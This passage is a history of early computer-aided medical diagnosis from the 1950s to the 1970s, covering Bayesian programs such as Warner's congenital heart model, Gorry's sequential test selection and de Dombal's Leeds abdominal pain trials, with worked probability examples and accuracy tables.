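# Early medical computing and the 1970s debate over whether clinicians would accept computer-aided decisions

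## Computers and doctors before 1970

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers used the term "computer-aided diagnosis" for programs that take findings about a patient and return a list of likely diseases. Work on such programs began in the late 1950s, mostly in American medical schools, and by the 1970s some of them matched or beat doctors in tests. Hardly any went into everyday use, and their builders argued with one another and with practising doctors about why. Proposed explanations included that doctors felt threatened, that typing in the findings took too long, that nobody could follow how a program reached its answer, and that nobody knew who would be legally liable for a mistake. The same explanations come up today about medical AI, now discussed under the broader term "clinical decision support", which means any software that advises clinicians about a particular patient.

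### What there was to compute

A diagnosis starts with findings, which are symptoms the patient reports, signs the doctor sees or feels, and test results. The doctor uses the first few findings to list the diseases that could explain them. This list is the differential diagnosis, and the doctor then looks for further findings that would tell these diseases apart. Someone with pain low on the right side of the belly may have appendicitis, a kidney stone, or nothing that needs treatment. An examination and a blood count shorten the list but often leave more than one possibility. The surgeon still has to decide whether to operate, weighing the harm of removing a healthy appendix against the much greater harm of leaving an inflamed one in.

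Much of diagnosis looks like clerical work, in which the doctor remembers which findings go with which diseases, compares them with the patient's, and rules diseases out. Remembering all this was becoming harder. James Shannon, director of the US National Institutes of Health, said in 1956 that physicians could not keep up with the growth of published research. In 1964 Vladimir Zworykin, the television pioneer, who had turned to medical electronics, described the computer's memory as an extension of the physician's own. *Digital Futures Past*, a short history of medical computing (Greene and Lea, 2019), reports both remarks. Zworykin belonged to a team working on blood diseases, whose main paper, *Digital Computer as Aid to Differential Diagnosis* (Lipkin, Engle and colleagues, 1961), begins by describing the same problem and adds that doctors were coping by specialising ever more narrowly.

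Doctors also disagreed with one another. In the late 1940s a group that included the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy and the radiologist Henry Garland gave the same chest X-rays to several experienced readers. The readers often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier readings of the same film. A computer would at least be consistent, but the disagreement was a problem for programmers too. As Greene and Lea point out, nobody could easily tell whether the computer was right if experts differed about the correct diagnosis.

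### The questionnaire and the card deck

One route to machine diagnosis began with the Cornell Medical Index, a paper questionnaire of 195 yes-or-no questions. Keeve Brodman, a psychiatrist at Cornell's medical school in New York, started work on it with a few colleagues in 1947, and it came out in 1949. In *The Cornell Medical Index*, Brodman and Erdmann (1949) wanted to collect the main facts of a patient's history "without expenditure of the physician's time", so the patient filled in the form before the interview. In a follow-up paper, Brodman described a four-page sheet in informal language that anyone who could read simple English could manage, with many questions about psychological troubles.

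The follow-up paper went beyond using the form to take histories and examined how well a physician could diagnose patients from the completed sheet alone. The physician could often predict which diseases the hospital would go on to find. This required little more than the 195 answers, which could be stored on a few punched cards. Van Woerkom and Brodman took each patient's answers, sex and age, together with the diagnoses that hospital doctors had reached after a full examination and laboratory tests, and worked out a statistical method for getting from the answers to the diagnoses. In *Interpretation of Symptoms with a Data-Processing Machine* (May 1959), Brodman, van Woerkom and colleagues rejected the common view that interpreting symptoms is largely intuitive. They wrote that the process could be "in all aspects logical" and that an ordinary data-processing machine could carry it out.

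The system grew into the Medical Data Screen, which Brodman's team tried on nearly 6,000 outpatients. The historian Andrew Lea argues in a 2019 article that the history of computerised diagnosis has to include such paper forms, because the Screen rested on them (abstract in Johns Hopkins History of Medicine, *Andrew Lea publishes in Isis Journal of the History of Science Society*, 2019). The Screen also inherited their weaknesses. When researchers used similar health questionnaires in other countries, translation problems and cultural differences made the answers much less uniform than they had hoped, as Cummings recounts in *Don't Mind Me*, a review of Lea's book on the subject. The Screen was also judged against the hospital's diagnoses, so a perfect score meant agreeing with the hospital's doctors even when they were wrong.

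Nash's *Differential Diagnosis* (1954) described an apparatus in which the user lined up cardboard strips, each standing for a symptom or sign, and read off the diseases that remained possible. One version, the Logoscope, covered 82 signs and symptoms and 337 diseases, according to *A Survey of Medical Diagnostic Software*. In 1958 Martin Lipkin and James Hardy, at Cornell, published a mechanical method that adapted this approach to blood diseases, replacing the strips with punched cards. The cards held details from the clinical history, the physical examination, the blood smear and the bone marrow. The method compared the patient's findings with the known pattern of each disease and kept the diseases that fit.

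The same comparison soon moved to a digital computer. *Correlation of Data with a Digital Computer in the Differential Diagnosis* (Lipkin, 1960) described a version that produced a written list of candidate diseases and a statement of whether the findings were enough to settle the diagnosis or the doctor needed more. The trial in the 1961 paper was small, covering 20 blood diseases and 49 hospital cases, though the field would soon make large promises.

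A bolder experiment did without the textbook patterns, according to the proceedings of IBM's first medical symposium, held in June 1959. It used a program by Taffee Tanimoto, an IBM mathematician who had devised a measure of similarity to help a botanist classify plants. B. J. Davis, a hematologist at Mount Sinai Hospital, supplied data on blood diseases, and an IBM 704 computer grouped the symptoms and signs into clusters that largely agreed with the textbooks. Davis and colleagues thought that machines might eventually revise the tables of disease, perhaps more accurately than physicians could. By 1969 the Cornell team claimed much less. Greene and Lea report that the most it could promise was an algorithm that matched the existing textbooks, even in a branch of medicine that fits a logical tree more easily than most.

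### Ledley and Lusted's programme

Each of these projects had a method for one set of data. Robert Ledley, a dentist by training who had moved into computing, and Lee Lusted, a radiologist, proposed a general theory. Their *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, published in *Science* in July 1959, divided the doctor's reasoning into three steps and assigned a branch of mathematics to each.

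The first step uses symbolic logic to list the possible diseases. If E is the body of medical knowledge, G the patient's findings and f the diagnosis, the task is to find the f for which E → (G → f) holds, meaning that, given what medicine knows, the findings imply the diagnosis. For example, there might be two diseases, A and B, and two findings, fever and rash. A patient may have either disease, both or neither, and the same goes for the findings, which makes sixteen combinations. If medicine knows that everyone with A has a fever, everyone with B has a rash, and nobody has either finding without one of the diseases, only six combinations are possible. If the patient has a fever and no rash, only one of the six fits, and the diagnosis is A. If the patient has both findings, three fit (A alone, B alone, or both together), and logic cannot narrow them further. Ledley and Lusted put great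 weight on this stage because they thought that most errors came from failing to consider a disease.

They then ranked the remaining diagnoses by probability using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating the probability of a disease when a finding is observed. The theorem needs two kinds of number. The first is how often patients with a given disease show the findings, which is the sort of information found in textbooks and should hold for every doctor. The second is how common the disease is among a particular doctor's patients. This varies with the place, the season and the kind of practice, so each doctor would have to estimate it and keep it up to date.

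The last step, choosing a treatment, uses value theory. Suppose the patient with fever and rash has A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Treatment X is worth 10 points if the disease is A and nothing if it is B; treatment Y is worth 6 either way. X has an expected value of 7 and Y of 6, so the doctor should choose X. Where the doctor cannot put probabilities on the diseases, Ledley and Lusted proposed the maximin principle from game theory, under which the doctor picks the treatment whose worst outcome is least bad, if necessary mixing treatments in fixed proportions. In this example the doctor would pick Y, since its worst result is 6 and X's is 0. Even when the probabilities are correct, the choice of treatment also depends on the values someone assigns to the outcomes.

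Nearly all doctors lacked a computer, but they could begin with edge-notched cards. These had a row of holes around the rim, each standing for a finding or a disease. The doctor kept one card for every patient already diagnosed and clipped open the holes that applied. To find the patients with a particular finding, the doctor pushed a long needle through that hole in the whole deck and lifted, and the clipped cards dropped out. Repeating this for each finding left the past patients who resembled the present one, and counting their diagnoses gave the probabilities. The cards were meant as preparation for the day when the doctor could feed the records to a machine. *Edge-Punch Card as a Tool in Differential Diagnosis* (Athreya, Athreya and Coriell, 1970) still recommended such a system for common childhood diseases.

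Newspapers liked the idea, and the *New York Post* ran the headline "Dr. Univac Wanted in Surgery," according to History of Information, an online chronology. Ledley and Lusted told journalists that computers would aid physicians, not replace them, and that the work would be hard because so much medical information is not numerical. They were just as cautious in a second paper that November, written for engineers, *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959). They noted that few studies existed and that much work remained in trying the methods under practical conditions. They thought communication between doctor and computer was technically feasible, but that realistic applications still needed a great deal of research and planning.

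In 1999 Fieschi and Gouvernet, in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, praised the three steps as still valid but described several limitations of the model. It records findings only as present or absent, which does not suit measurements such as blood pressure. It works best for a patient with a single illness. Most seriously, in their view, it assumes that all the findings are available at once, so it does not explain how a doctor decides what to ask next. Ten years after the *Science* paper, Ledley (1969), in *Practical problems in the use of computers in medical diagnosis*, did allow a symptom to be undetermined as well as present or absent.

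### The machines

The lack of dialogue between program and doctor was partly due to the hardware. Computers of the late 1950s were mainframes, large central machines that each served a whole institution. Their usual input was the punched card, a stiff card that encodes data in the positions of its holes. Users worked in batch, which meant that someone filled in a form, a clerk punched the cards, the deck waited its turn, and a printout came back later. A program run this way could not use the doctor's answer to one question to choose the next. Fieschi and Gouvernet think this is partly why the early programs tried to take in the entire record at once.

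Medical schools took to computers quickly. In 1958, American medical schools had 40 IBM mainframes. At Tulane, in New Orleans, physicians and engineers coded medical records with pencil marks on special cards, and a machine converted the marks into punched holes. By 1960 they were keeping hundreds of patients' records on a single reel of magnetic tape. Ordinary hospitals adopted computers more slowly, and mostly for business. In a 1968 survey for the National Center for Health Services Research and Development, about half of the 1,200 American hospitals with more than 200 beds used computers for some business function, and only about 15 per cent of those had any working clinical or medical research application.

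Interactive use, in which a person types at a terminal and gets a reply at once, depended on time-sharing, in which a computer switches among its users so fast that each seems to have it alone. The Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston started a time-sharing project in 1962 with the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, whose engineer Jordan Baruch connected dial-up terminals around the hospital to a mainframe across the river in Cambridge. The system broke down under the load of real patient care, and the record was unavailable for hours at a time. Octo Barnett, the physician who ran the hospital's side, later recalled that the programs had worked only for days or weeks at a time, alongside the normal routine and with research staff operating them. The partners ended the project, although Barnett went on to build an influential laboratory at the hospital.

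Better terminals appeared in the late 1960s. *A Computer-Based Medical Record* (Kiely, Juergens and colleagues, 1968) reported early experience at the Mayo Clinic with a video screen and a light-pen, a stylus for pointing at items on the screen. Physicians could use them to enter a history and examination in ordinary English words. Amid such advances, the physician William Schwartz forecast in 1970 that computers would take over some of the doctor's intellectual work. In 1973 Stanford installed SUMEX-AIM, a computer shared by medical AI projects across the United States. Researchers elsewhere could usually reach it with a local telephone call, through a modem with a cradle for the handset (Shortliffe and Shah, *AI in Medicine*, 2022).

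### Main systems, 1959 to 1982

- 1959: Brodman's group interprets the Cornell questionnaire by machine. Ledley and Lusted publish their proposal.
- 1961: Lipkin's group reports on 20 blood diseases. Homer Warner, a cardiologist in Salt Lake City, applies Bayes' theorem to congenital heart disease.
- 1963: Gwilym Lodwick, a radiologist, publishes a method for predicting from chest X-rays whether a patient with lung cancer will be alive a year later. Lodwick scores the films by eye and the computer handles the numbers. *Fifty years of computer analysis in chest imaging* credits Lodwick with introducing the term "computer-aided diagnosis" to the scientific literature in 1966.
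- 1963–1964: Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan, stores examination results, histories and laboratory data on an IBM 1440, and Morris Collen moves its mass health checkups to punched cards.
- 1966: Brodman and van Woerkom describe computer-aided screening for 100 common diseases.
- 1971: Timothy de Dombal's program for acute abdominal pain is in clinical use at Leeds, by the dating in *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems*. Work starts on INTERNIST-1, a program for the whole of internal medicine, at the University of Pittsburgh.
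- 1970s: CASNET, for glaucoma, and MYCIN, for choosing antibiotics, bring expert systems into medicine, meaning programs that draw conclusions from rules or facts elicited from human specialists. Edward Shortliffe's book on MYCIN comes out in 1976.
- 1982: Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, report how the program did on 19 published hospital cases.

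## Diagnosis by probability

Ledley and Lusted had proposed ranking diagnoses by Bayes' theorem and left others to find the probabilities it required. Homer Warner's laboratory in Salt Lake City took up the idea in 1960 after reading their paper for engineers, and by 1961 it had a program that diagnosed heart defects. Other groups soon applied the theorem to thyroid disease, upper abdominal pain and Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder. The calculation is short enough to do by hand, and working through it shows most of the problems these programs ran into.

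### A worked example

Suppose a patient has exactly one of k diseases, D1 to Dk, and shows a set of findings F. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of D1 as

P(D1 | F) = P(D1) × P(F | D1) ÷ [P(D1) × P(F | D1) + … + P(Dk) × P(F | Dk)]

P(D1), called the prior, is how common the disease is, and P(F | D1) is how often patients with the disease show the findings. Ledley and Lusted had asked for both numbers. The part in square brackets adds up the product of these two numbers for every disease, so the resulting probabilities always sum to 1.

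In a hypothetical hospital, half the patients with belly pain have non-specific pain, which goes away without anyone finding a cause. Another 30 per cent have appendicitis, and 20 per cent have something else. One patient has tenderness low on the right side (finding A) and a stab of pain when the examiner presses there and suddenly lets go (finding B).

| Disease | Prior | Frequency of A | Frequency of B | Product | Probability |
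|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific pain | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.104 |
| Appendicitis | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.875 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.021 |

The products add up to 0.192, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The two findings raise the probability of appendicitis from 0.3 to 0.875.

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.7 gives the right frequency for the pair only under conditional independence, which means that among patients with a given disease, knowing one finding doesn't change the probability of the other. That is doubtful here, since both findings come from the same inflamed spot. Suppose that among patients who are tender there, 70 per cent also have the stab of pain, whatever their disease. Finding B then adds no information once A is known. The correct products are 0.070, 0.168 and 0.014, and the probability of appendicitis is 0.667, the same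 as with finding A alone. The first calculation counted the same evidence twice. A surgeon who operates when the probability reaches 80 per cent would operate if given the first figure, but wait if given the correct one.

The calculated probability was wrong even though every frequency in the table was correct. Appendicitis ranks first with or without this kind of error, so a trial that checks only whether the program put the right disease at the top can miss it.

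Programmers assumed that findings were independent of one another within each disease because they had little choice. Fifty yes-or-no findings can combine in 2 to the power of 50 ways, roughly a million billion, and without this assumption they would have had to know how often each combination occurs in each disease. By assuming independence, they needed only 50 numbers per disease.

### Warner's heart program

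Warner worked on congenital heart disease, meaning heart defects present from birth. These defects suited a trial because doctors could usually establish the true diagnosis afterwards, either by surgery or by threading a catheter into the heart to measure pressures and oxygen. *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (1961), by Warner, Toronto and colleagues, included a table of 33 diagnoses, one of them "normal", against 50 findings, such as age group, blueness of the skin, the place and timing of heart murmurs, and features of the electrocardiogram. Each cell gave the frequency of one finding in one disease. For instance, severe blueness with clubbed fingertips had a frequency of 65 per cent in one form of tricuspid atresia, in which a heart valve has failed to form.

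The doctor examined the patient and ticked a checklist. A computer read the ticks from a punched card and printed every diagnosis with a probability above 1 per cent. For a finding the patient did not have, the program multiplied by 1 minus the finding's frequency. In the invented example, the products for a patient with finding A but not B would be 0.080, 0.072 and 0.016. The probability of appendicitis would fall to 0.43, just behind non-specific pain at 0.48.

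Absent findings changed the program's diagnosis of one of Warner's patients, an adult who tired easily and got breathless lying flat. Using only the findings present, the program favoured tetralogy of Fallot, which combines a hole between the heart's lower chambers with a narrowed path to the lungs. When it also used the absent findings, the probability of Fallot dropped to 0.11 and that of simple narrowing of the path to the lungs rose to 0.83. Catheter studies and surgery confirmed the narrowing. If the patient had not reported breathlessness when lying flat, the probability of simple narrowing would have been 0.97. Because a single finding could change the result this much, Warner's team wanted only findings that a doctor could observe reliably.

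Warner and colleagues also warned that double counting redundant findings would produce an "unreal increase" in some probabilities. They merged clubbed fingers with severe blueness because the two appeared in the same patients. For mutually exclusive findings, such as age bands, the program used one term for the whole group. But their rule excluded only findings that invariably occur together, so findings that merely tend to occur together could stay. The list included both shortness of breath and easy fatigue, although many patients would probably complain of both. They nevertheless wrote that, with a correct table and accurate observations, "the calculated probabilities will be correct", which is true only if the findings are independent within each disease.

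The table was partly guesswork. The team drew on published studies and on 1,035 patients sent to their laboratory. Several diagnoses had an incidence of 0.001, or about one patient in the whole series, which was too few to measure how often each of 50 findings occurred. For rare defects, the team reasoned from how the defect would disturb the circulation.

On the first 36 cases, the program's leading diagnosis was right at least as often as those of three experienced cardiologists working from the same information. Warner's team said that 36 cases were too few to establish the program's accuracy. *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*, by Toronto, Veasy and Warner, reported a more careful comparison in 1963. Three physicians made 202 sets of observations on 74 patients, each listing possible diagnoses with a probability for each. The program then worked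 from the findings that physician had ticked.

| Physician | Right diagnosis listed, physician | Right diagnosis listed, program | Average probability given to it, physician | Average probability given to it, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pediatric cardiologist | 95% | 89% | 76% | 73% |
| Clinical physiologist | 96% | 93% | 63% | 67% |
| Resident (doctor in training) | 76% | 88% | 48% | 50% |
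| All | 88% | 90% | 61% | 62% |

The standard was generous, since a diagnosis counted as listed with a probability of just 1 per cent. The experienced doctors listed the right diagnosis slightly more often than the program did, but the resident listed it much less often than the program did using the resident's own ticks. The program therefore helped the least experienced doctor, though it could not correct poor observations. It gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 73 per cent with the cardiologist's ticks and 50 per cent with the resident's.

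The two experienced doctors' initials match those of George Veasy and Alan Toronto, who helped build the table and write the paper. Toronto and colleagues described the equation and table together as a mathematical model of their own ideas about diagnosis. The program's probabilities correlated far better with Veasy's and Toronto's (0.73 and 0.64) than with the resident's (0.19), but this agreement was partly circular because the two doctors had helped supply the program's numbers.

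Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964), in *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease*, claimed accuracy equal to that of an experienced specialist. By then the program covered 35 disease classes and 57 findings. Gorry's MIT doctoral thesis, *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1967), gives the results for 83 patients. The score was the average probability assigned to the right diagnosis, multiplied by the fraction of cases in which that diagnosis was given a probability above 1 per cent. A clinical physiologist scored 0.66, a pediatric cardiologist 0.67 and the program 0.64. The program therefore did about as well as the specialists in their own field, using their own observations.

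Other fields had similar successes. John Overall and Clyde Williams built a thyroid program from 879 cases and 21 measures, and it agreed with the clinical diagnosis in over 96 per cent of cases with nearly complete data. They assumed the measures were independent, though they admitted this was suspect. Counting related measures as separate evidence probably did little harm to the ranking of diagnoses, because there were only a few to separate. It would have harmed the probabilities more, but nobody was checking their accuracy.

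### Patients who did not fit the table

Bayes' theorem in this form requires the patient to have exactly one disease from the list, but heart defects often occur together. Neither a narrowed pulmonary valve nor a hole between the upper chambers normally turns a patient blue, but the two together can. Multiplying the frequencies for either defect alone would therefore make the pair look impossible in a blue patient. Veasy, Warner and Toronto explained in their 1968 textbook chapter, *Computer Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*, that each such combination had to be treated as a new disease with its own row of frequencies. They also split defects by severity, so that a hole between the lower chambers became three diseases, partly because surgeons would operate on only one of them. This works for a few dozen heart conditions, but 100 diseases have 4,950 possible pairs.

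A disease missing from the program's list is hard to notice, because the probabilities add up to 1 over the diseases that are on it. A patient with any other disease still gets a ranking, sometimes with a high probability at the top. Veasy and colleagues called their list obviously incomplete and named several omissions, including a heart that points to the right side of the chest.

The prior probabilities also changed. The laboratory first put the incidence of a hole between the heart's upper chambers at 0.081. After a review of 637 cases, that figure rose to 0.160, and the incidence of aortic narrowing rose from 0.045 to 0.095. If the incidences of the other diseases fell in proportion and nothing else in the table changed, a patient whose findings gave the upper-chamber defect a probability of 0.40 under the old figure would get about 0.59 under the new one. In the 1963 trial, about 32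 per cent of observations were of patients with no defect, but the table had assumed 10 per cent.

Veasy's group expected the figures to differ again at other laboratories, particularly any that saw mainly one age group. Some reports from elsewhere were encouraging. Robert Bruce tried the original table on a small series and found it workable, though some frequencies differed from those in his own patients. Gustafson had to modify the table before using it, but then found that the program did better than six examining physicians, two of them pediatric cardiologists. Local data were still needed, and collecting them took a great deal of work. Reale, Maccacaro and colleagues (1968), in *Computer Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*, examined the mathematical approach in 1,184 patients, each with a diagnosis settled by catheter, operation or autopsy, using 46 items grouped into 25 sets.

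The checklist at Salt Lake City had forced doctors to call every finding present or absent, though they were often unsure. The later version let them enter a weight, a, from 0 to 1. For a finding with frequency p in a disease, the program used a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p) as the multiplier. A weight of 1 gives p and a weight of 0 gives 1 − p, as before. A weight of 0.5 gives 0.5 for every disease, so the finding does not affect the comparison. The team also removed most of the symptoms patients reported, such as fatigue and chest pain, because they were hard to assess and helped little. It kept squatting, which a doctor could see.

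### Choosing the next test

Warner's program needed a completed checklist before it could start. Anthony Gorry objected that this could mean paying for an unnecessary X-ray, and that doctors instead choose each test based on the last result. Gorry's program ran interactively on MIT's time-sharing system, using medical data that Octo Barnett obtained. It could choose tests, which Fieschi and Gouvernet later noted was missing from Ledley and Lusted's model.

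The program assigned each test a burden, covering money, discomfort and risk, and each mistaken diagnosis a loss, both measured on the same scale. At every step it used Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities and calculated the expected loss of stopping there and naming the best diagnosis. It then estimated what the expected loss would be after each available test. The program requested the best test if that test was expected to reduce the loss by more than its burden, and otherwise stopped.

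After finding A, the invented patient with belly pain has a 0.667 probability of appendicitis. If any wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 100 points, stopping now and diagnosing appendicitis has an expected loss of 33.3 points. A test for finding B will be positive with probability 0.533. A positive result raises the probability of appendicitis to 0.875 and lowers the expected loss to 12.5 points. A negative result makes non-specific pain the most likely diagnosis by a small margin, at 0.476, and raises the expected loss to 52.4 points. Weighted by the probability of each result, the expected loss after the test is 31.1 points. The test therefore reduces the expected loss by 2.2 points, and the program should order it only if doing the test carries a smaller loss than that.

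The test is worth surprisingly little for one that can raise the probability of appendicitis to 0.875, because a positive result would not change the diagnosis and a negative one would change it only by a narrow margin. Double counting can also inflate the test's value. If B adds nothing once A is known, the test is worth nothing, but a program that assumes independence will still value it at 2.2 points. Gorry's inference routine could handle findings that were not independent, but someone had to identify them and supply the extra figures.

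The best way to choose tests would be to consider every sequence of tests and every result, but the number of possibilities grows very quickly. With ten yes-or-no tests, Gorry counted 20 situations after one test, 5,760 after three and 967,680 after five. So the program usually looked only one test ahead and, in some runs, considered only the tests relevant to the most likely disease. It could therefore miss a pair of tests that were useful only together.

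Gorry first tried the method on twelve bone tumour cases. The program agreed with the pathologist on ten of them when it had all the information, about 30 tests per case. When it chose its own tests, it reached the same twelve decisions with about 17 per case. Gorry conceded that the saving meant little in practice, because one X-ray supplied almost all of the findings at once.

For heart disease, Gorry used Warner's table and nine case histories that Warner provided. Given every finding, the new program returned the same probabilities as Warner's. Working sequentially, it began with seven tests of physical signs and selected an average of 5.8 more, compared with 33 for the complete set. The sequential method lost little, except for one patient whose two great arteries were transposed. The program gave the right diagnosis a probability of 0.20 with the full set of findings, but less than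 0.01 when it worked sequentially.

Gorry's tables also show that the leading diagnosis was right for only three of the nine patients, the same three with both methods. Nine cases are too few to judge Warner's table, and these may have been unusually hard. The comparison shows that choosing tests well can greatly reduce testing but cannot correct the underlying probabilities.

*Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) presented the method to doctors in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The program matched the accuracy of Warner's using an average of 6.9 tests. In a later commentary, Borst described it as mimicking a physician who looks at the problem, picks a test and looks again. But Gorry's thesis had sought strategies that suited a computer and judged them by how well they worked, whether or not any doctor reasoned that way.

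### Treating now or testing first

For the heart cases, Gorry had counted every mistake as equally bad, so the program named the most likely disease. In further runs on bone tumours, Gorry changed the losses assigned to different mistakes. When missing one type of tumour carried a very large loss, the program chose it at a probability of 0.24 over another at 0.76. That may be sensible if the losses are right. With a second serious tumour that was hard to rule out, the program gave that diagnosis to all seven simulated patients, though only two had it. In one case its probability was about 0.01. No single test was expected to change the decision enough to justify ordering it, so the program tended to stop early, while the diagnosis was still uncertain.

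A doctor in that position would normally want a decision about what to do more than a name for the disease. Gorry next turned to decision analysis, which compares possible actions by their expected value. This was the last of Ledley and Lusted's three steps, but the possible actions now included testing. In *Decision analysis as the basis for computer-aided management of acute renal failure* (1973), Gorry, Jerome Kassirer, Alvin Essig and William Schwartz applied it to patients whose kidneys had suddenly stopped working.

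Suppose a patient's kidneys have failed, and the cause is either tissue damage, with probability 0.8, or blocked urine flow, with probability 0.2. The values in this example are also invented. Supportive care is worth 90 points if the cause is damage and 30 if it is a blockage. Surgery is worth 50 points for damage and 80 for a blockage. The expected value of immediate supportive care is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78, and the expected value of immediate surgery is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56.

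The doctor could instead do an X-ray that settles the question but carries some risk, say 3 points' worth. The patient then gets the right treatment either way, for an expected value of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 − 3 = 85, so the doctor should test first. If the probability of a blockage were only 0.05, supportive care would be worth 87 and testing first 86.5, so the doctor should give supportive care without testing. The two options are equal at 0.06. Below that, the risk of the test outweighs the small chance of finding something that would change the treatment.

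Gorry's thesis assumed that tests do not alter the patient's condition. A risky kidney test can, and decision analysis accounts for this by including the harm in the calculation. However, someone must then assign a value to every combination of disease and treatment. Hospital records can show how often a blockage occurs, but not whether supportive care for an undetected blockage is worth 30 points or 50. Choosing 50 instead of 30 raises the probability of blockage at which testing becomes worthwhile from 0.06 to 0.10.

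The program's choice of test or treatment agreed with that of experts in 14 of 18 cases. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from a little over half to about nine in ten. Agreement is also a poor test of a method meant to improve on unaided judgment, because either choice might have been right in the other four cases, and only the outcomes of comparable patients could show which. Gorry was meanwhile losing confidence in probability alone as a basis for such programs, and the same year he argued for building them on the knowledge that experts use.

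## The Leeds trials of computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain

While Gorry was losing confidence in probability, surgeons at the General Infirmary in Leeds, England, were running a Bayesian program on patients as they came in. Timothy de Dombal, a surgeon and reader in clinical information science at the university, led the work. In a 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, Hasman called the program one of the first such systems in practical use and the first to be thoroughly evaluated.

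The team chose acute abdominal pain because it is common, a few conditions account for nearly all cases, and doctors diagnose it mainly by asking questions and examining the patient. An operation also often establishes the diagnosis soon afterwards, so the program's answers could be checked. The program chose among seven diagnoses: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, a blocked small bowel, pancreatitis, a perforated ulcer, diverticular disease and non-specific pain.

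De Dombal's group had found that doctors were reluctant to use computers and not very effective at it, so they designed a system that required no computing skill from them. The doctor filled in a printed form in ordinary English. A research assistant entered the answers, and within minutes the computer printed the probability of each diagnosis, also in English. For the doctor this was batch use, but the printout arrived before any operation, and the group called the system "real-time". They compared the program to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor may disregard.

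The Leeds team spent most of their preparation on the form. Warner's results had depended heavily on who ticked the findings. To avoid this problem, the team tested every item for observer variation, dropped those that different doctors interpreted differently, and wrote exact definitions for the rest. The frequencies came from the records of real patients.

### The first trial

From January to December 1971 the team followed every suitable emergency admission to the professorial surgical unit, 304 patients in total. Half had non-specific pain and 28 per cent had appendicitis. The program used the findings that the registrar, a middle-grade surgeon, recorded on first seeing the patient.

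| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Admitting doctor | 44.8% |
| House surgeon, the most junior grade (266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 77.0% |
| Most senior doctor to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

The fairest comparison is between the computer and the registrars, who had the same information and whose accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower. The senior doctors had an advantage because they often saw the patient some hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The team also reported that doctors of all grades together were right in 65.6 per cent of their 858 diagnoses. That is lower than the figure for any single grade on the ward, probably because it includes the admitting doctors.

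The program was scored strictly. Its 25 failures included eight patients whose disease was not on its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, and two whose findings could not be entered because the doctors disagreed about them. Without these ten patients, the score would have been 94.9 per cent.

For surgeons, the important errors were those between appendicitis and non-specific pain. The program recognised 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis. The senior doctors recognised 75 and diagnosed six of the others with non-specific pain, and those six waited more than eight hours for surgery. The senior doctors also diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who had only non-specific pain, while the program did so in six. Surgeons performed twenty-odd operations in which they found nothing to treat. The team estimated that following the printout would have reduced this number to six without delaying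 any case of appendicitis.

That estimate is hypothetical, because the team withheld the printout from the surgeons to avoid influencing their decisions. The trial therefore compared the program with doctors and could not show how surgeons would use the printout. Some might have ignored it, and others might have followed it when it was wrong. The standard for a correct diagnosis was also somewhat unreliable. "Non-specific pain" covered patients who got better and went home, so a mild appendicitis that settled by itself would have been put in that category, and a doctor who spotted it would have been marked wrong.

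### Doctors' estimates in place of records

Collecting records on hundreds of patients is slow, and several researchers thought that experienced doctors could estimate the frequencies instead. Warner's team had done this for rare heart defects. In *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians* (1972), Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues tested the idea on 472 patients at Leeds. They ran the same program twice on each patient, once with frequencies from past cases and once with doctors' estimates.

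The program was right in 91.1 per cent of cases when it used frequencies counted from patient records and in 82.2 per cent when it used doctors' estimates of them, according to *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979), a review for the US Navy that covered 58 tested systems. The lower figure is close to the accuracy of senior doctors at Leeds working without a computer, which suggests that most of the program's advantage came from the counted cases rather than from its faultless arithmetic. Perhaps doctors also know more than they can put into numbers, in which case the estimates understated what they knew.

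Other evidence supports this. Rogers and colleagues found that different formulas applied to the same data usually gave similar accuracy, while the accuracy of Bayes' theorem ranged from 57 to 100 per cent across different sets of data. The results for doctors' estimates conflict, though. Another group also saw accuracy drop from 84 per cent to below 70 when it used doctors' opinions, but Gustafson's group found that estimates did as well as records and cost less to collect.

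### When the trial ended

De Dombal's team continued the study until August 1972 and in 1974 reported on 552 patients. The program's diagnosis was correct in 91.5 per cent of cases and the senior doctors' in 81.2 per cent. At the rate of the first eleven months, the team would have seen about 550 patients in twenty months, so this series almost certainly includes the original 304. It is better read as a longer study of the same ward than as independent confirmation.

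The doctors' practice changed during the trial, however. The share of diseased appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36 per cent to 4 per cent, and the number of needless operations dropped sharply. After the trial ended, both figures moved back towards their earlier levels.

The percentages rest on few patients. The unit saw about eight cases of appendicitis a month in 1971, so a rate of 4 per cent over several months could mean one or two perforations. Still, it is striking that results improved during the trial and worsened afterwards. If the study had taught the surgeons something lasting about abdominal pain, they should have kept at least some of it for a while. The relapse suggests that the improvement depended on something present only during the trial, perhaps the printout, the duty to complete the form, or knowing that somebody would compare each diagnosis with the outcome.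 The arrival of new junior surgeons may also explain part of the relapse.

### Eight hospitals

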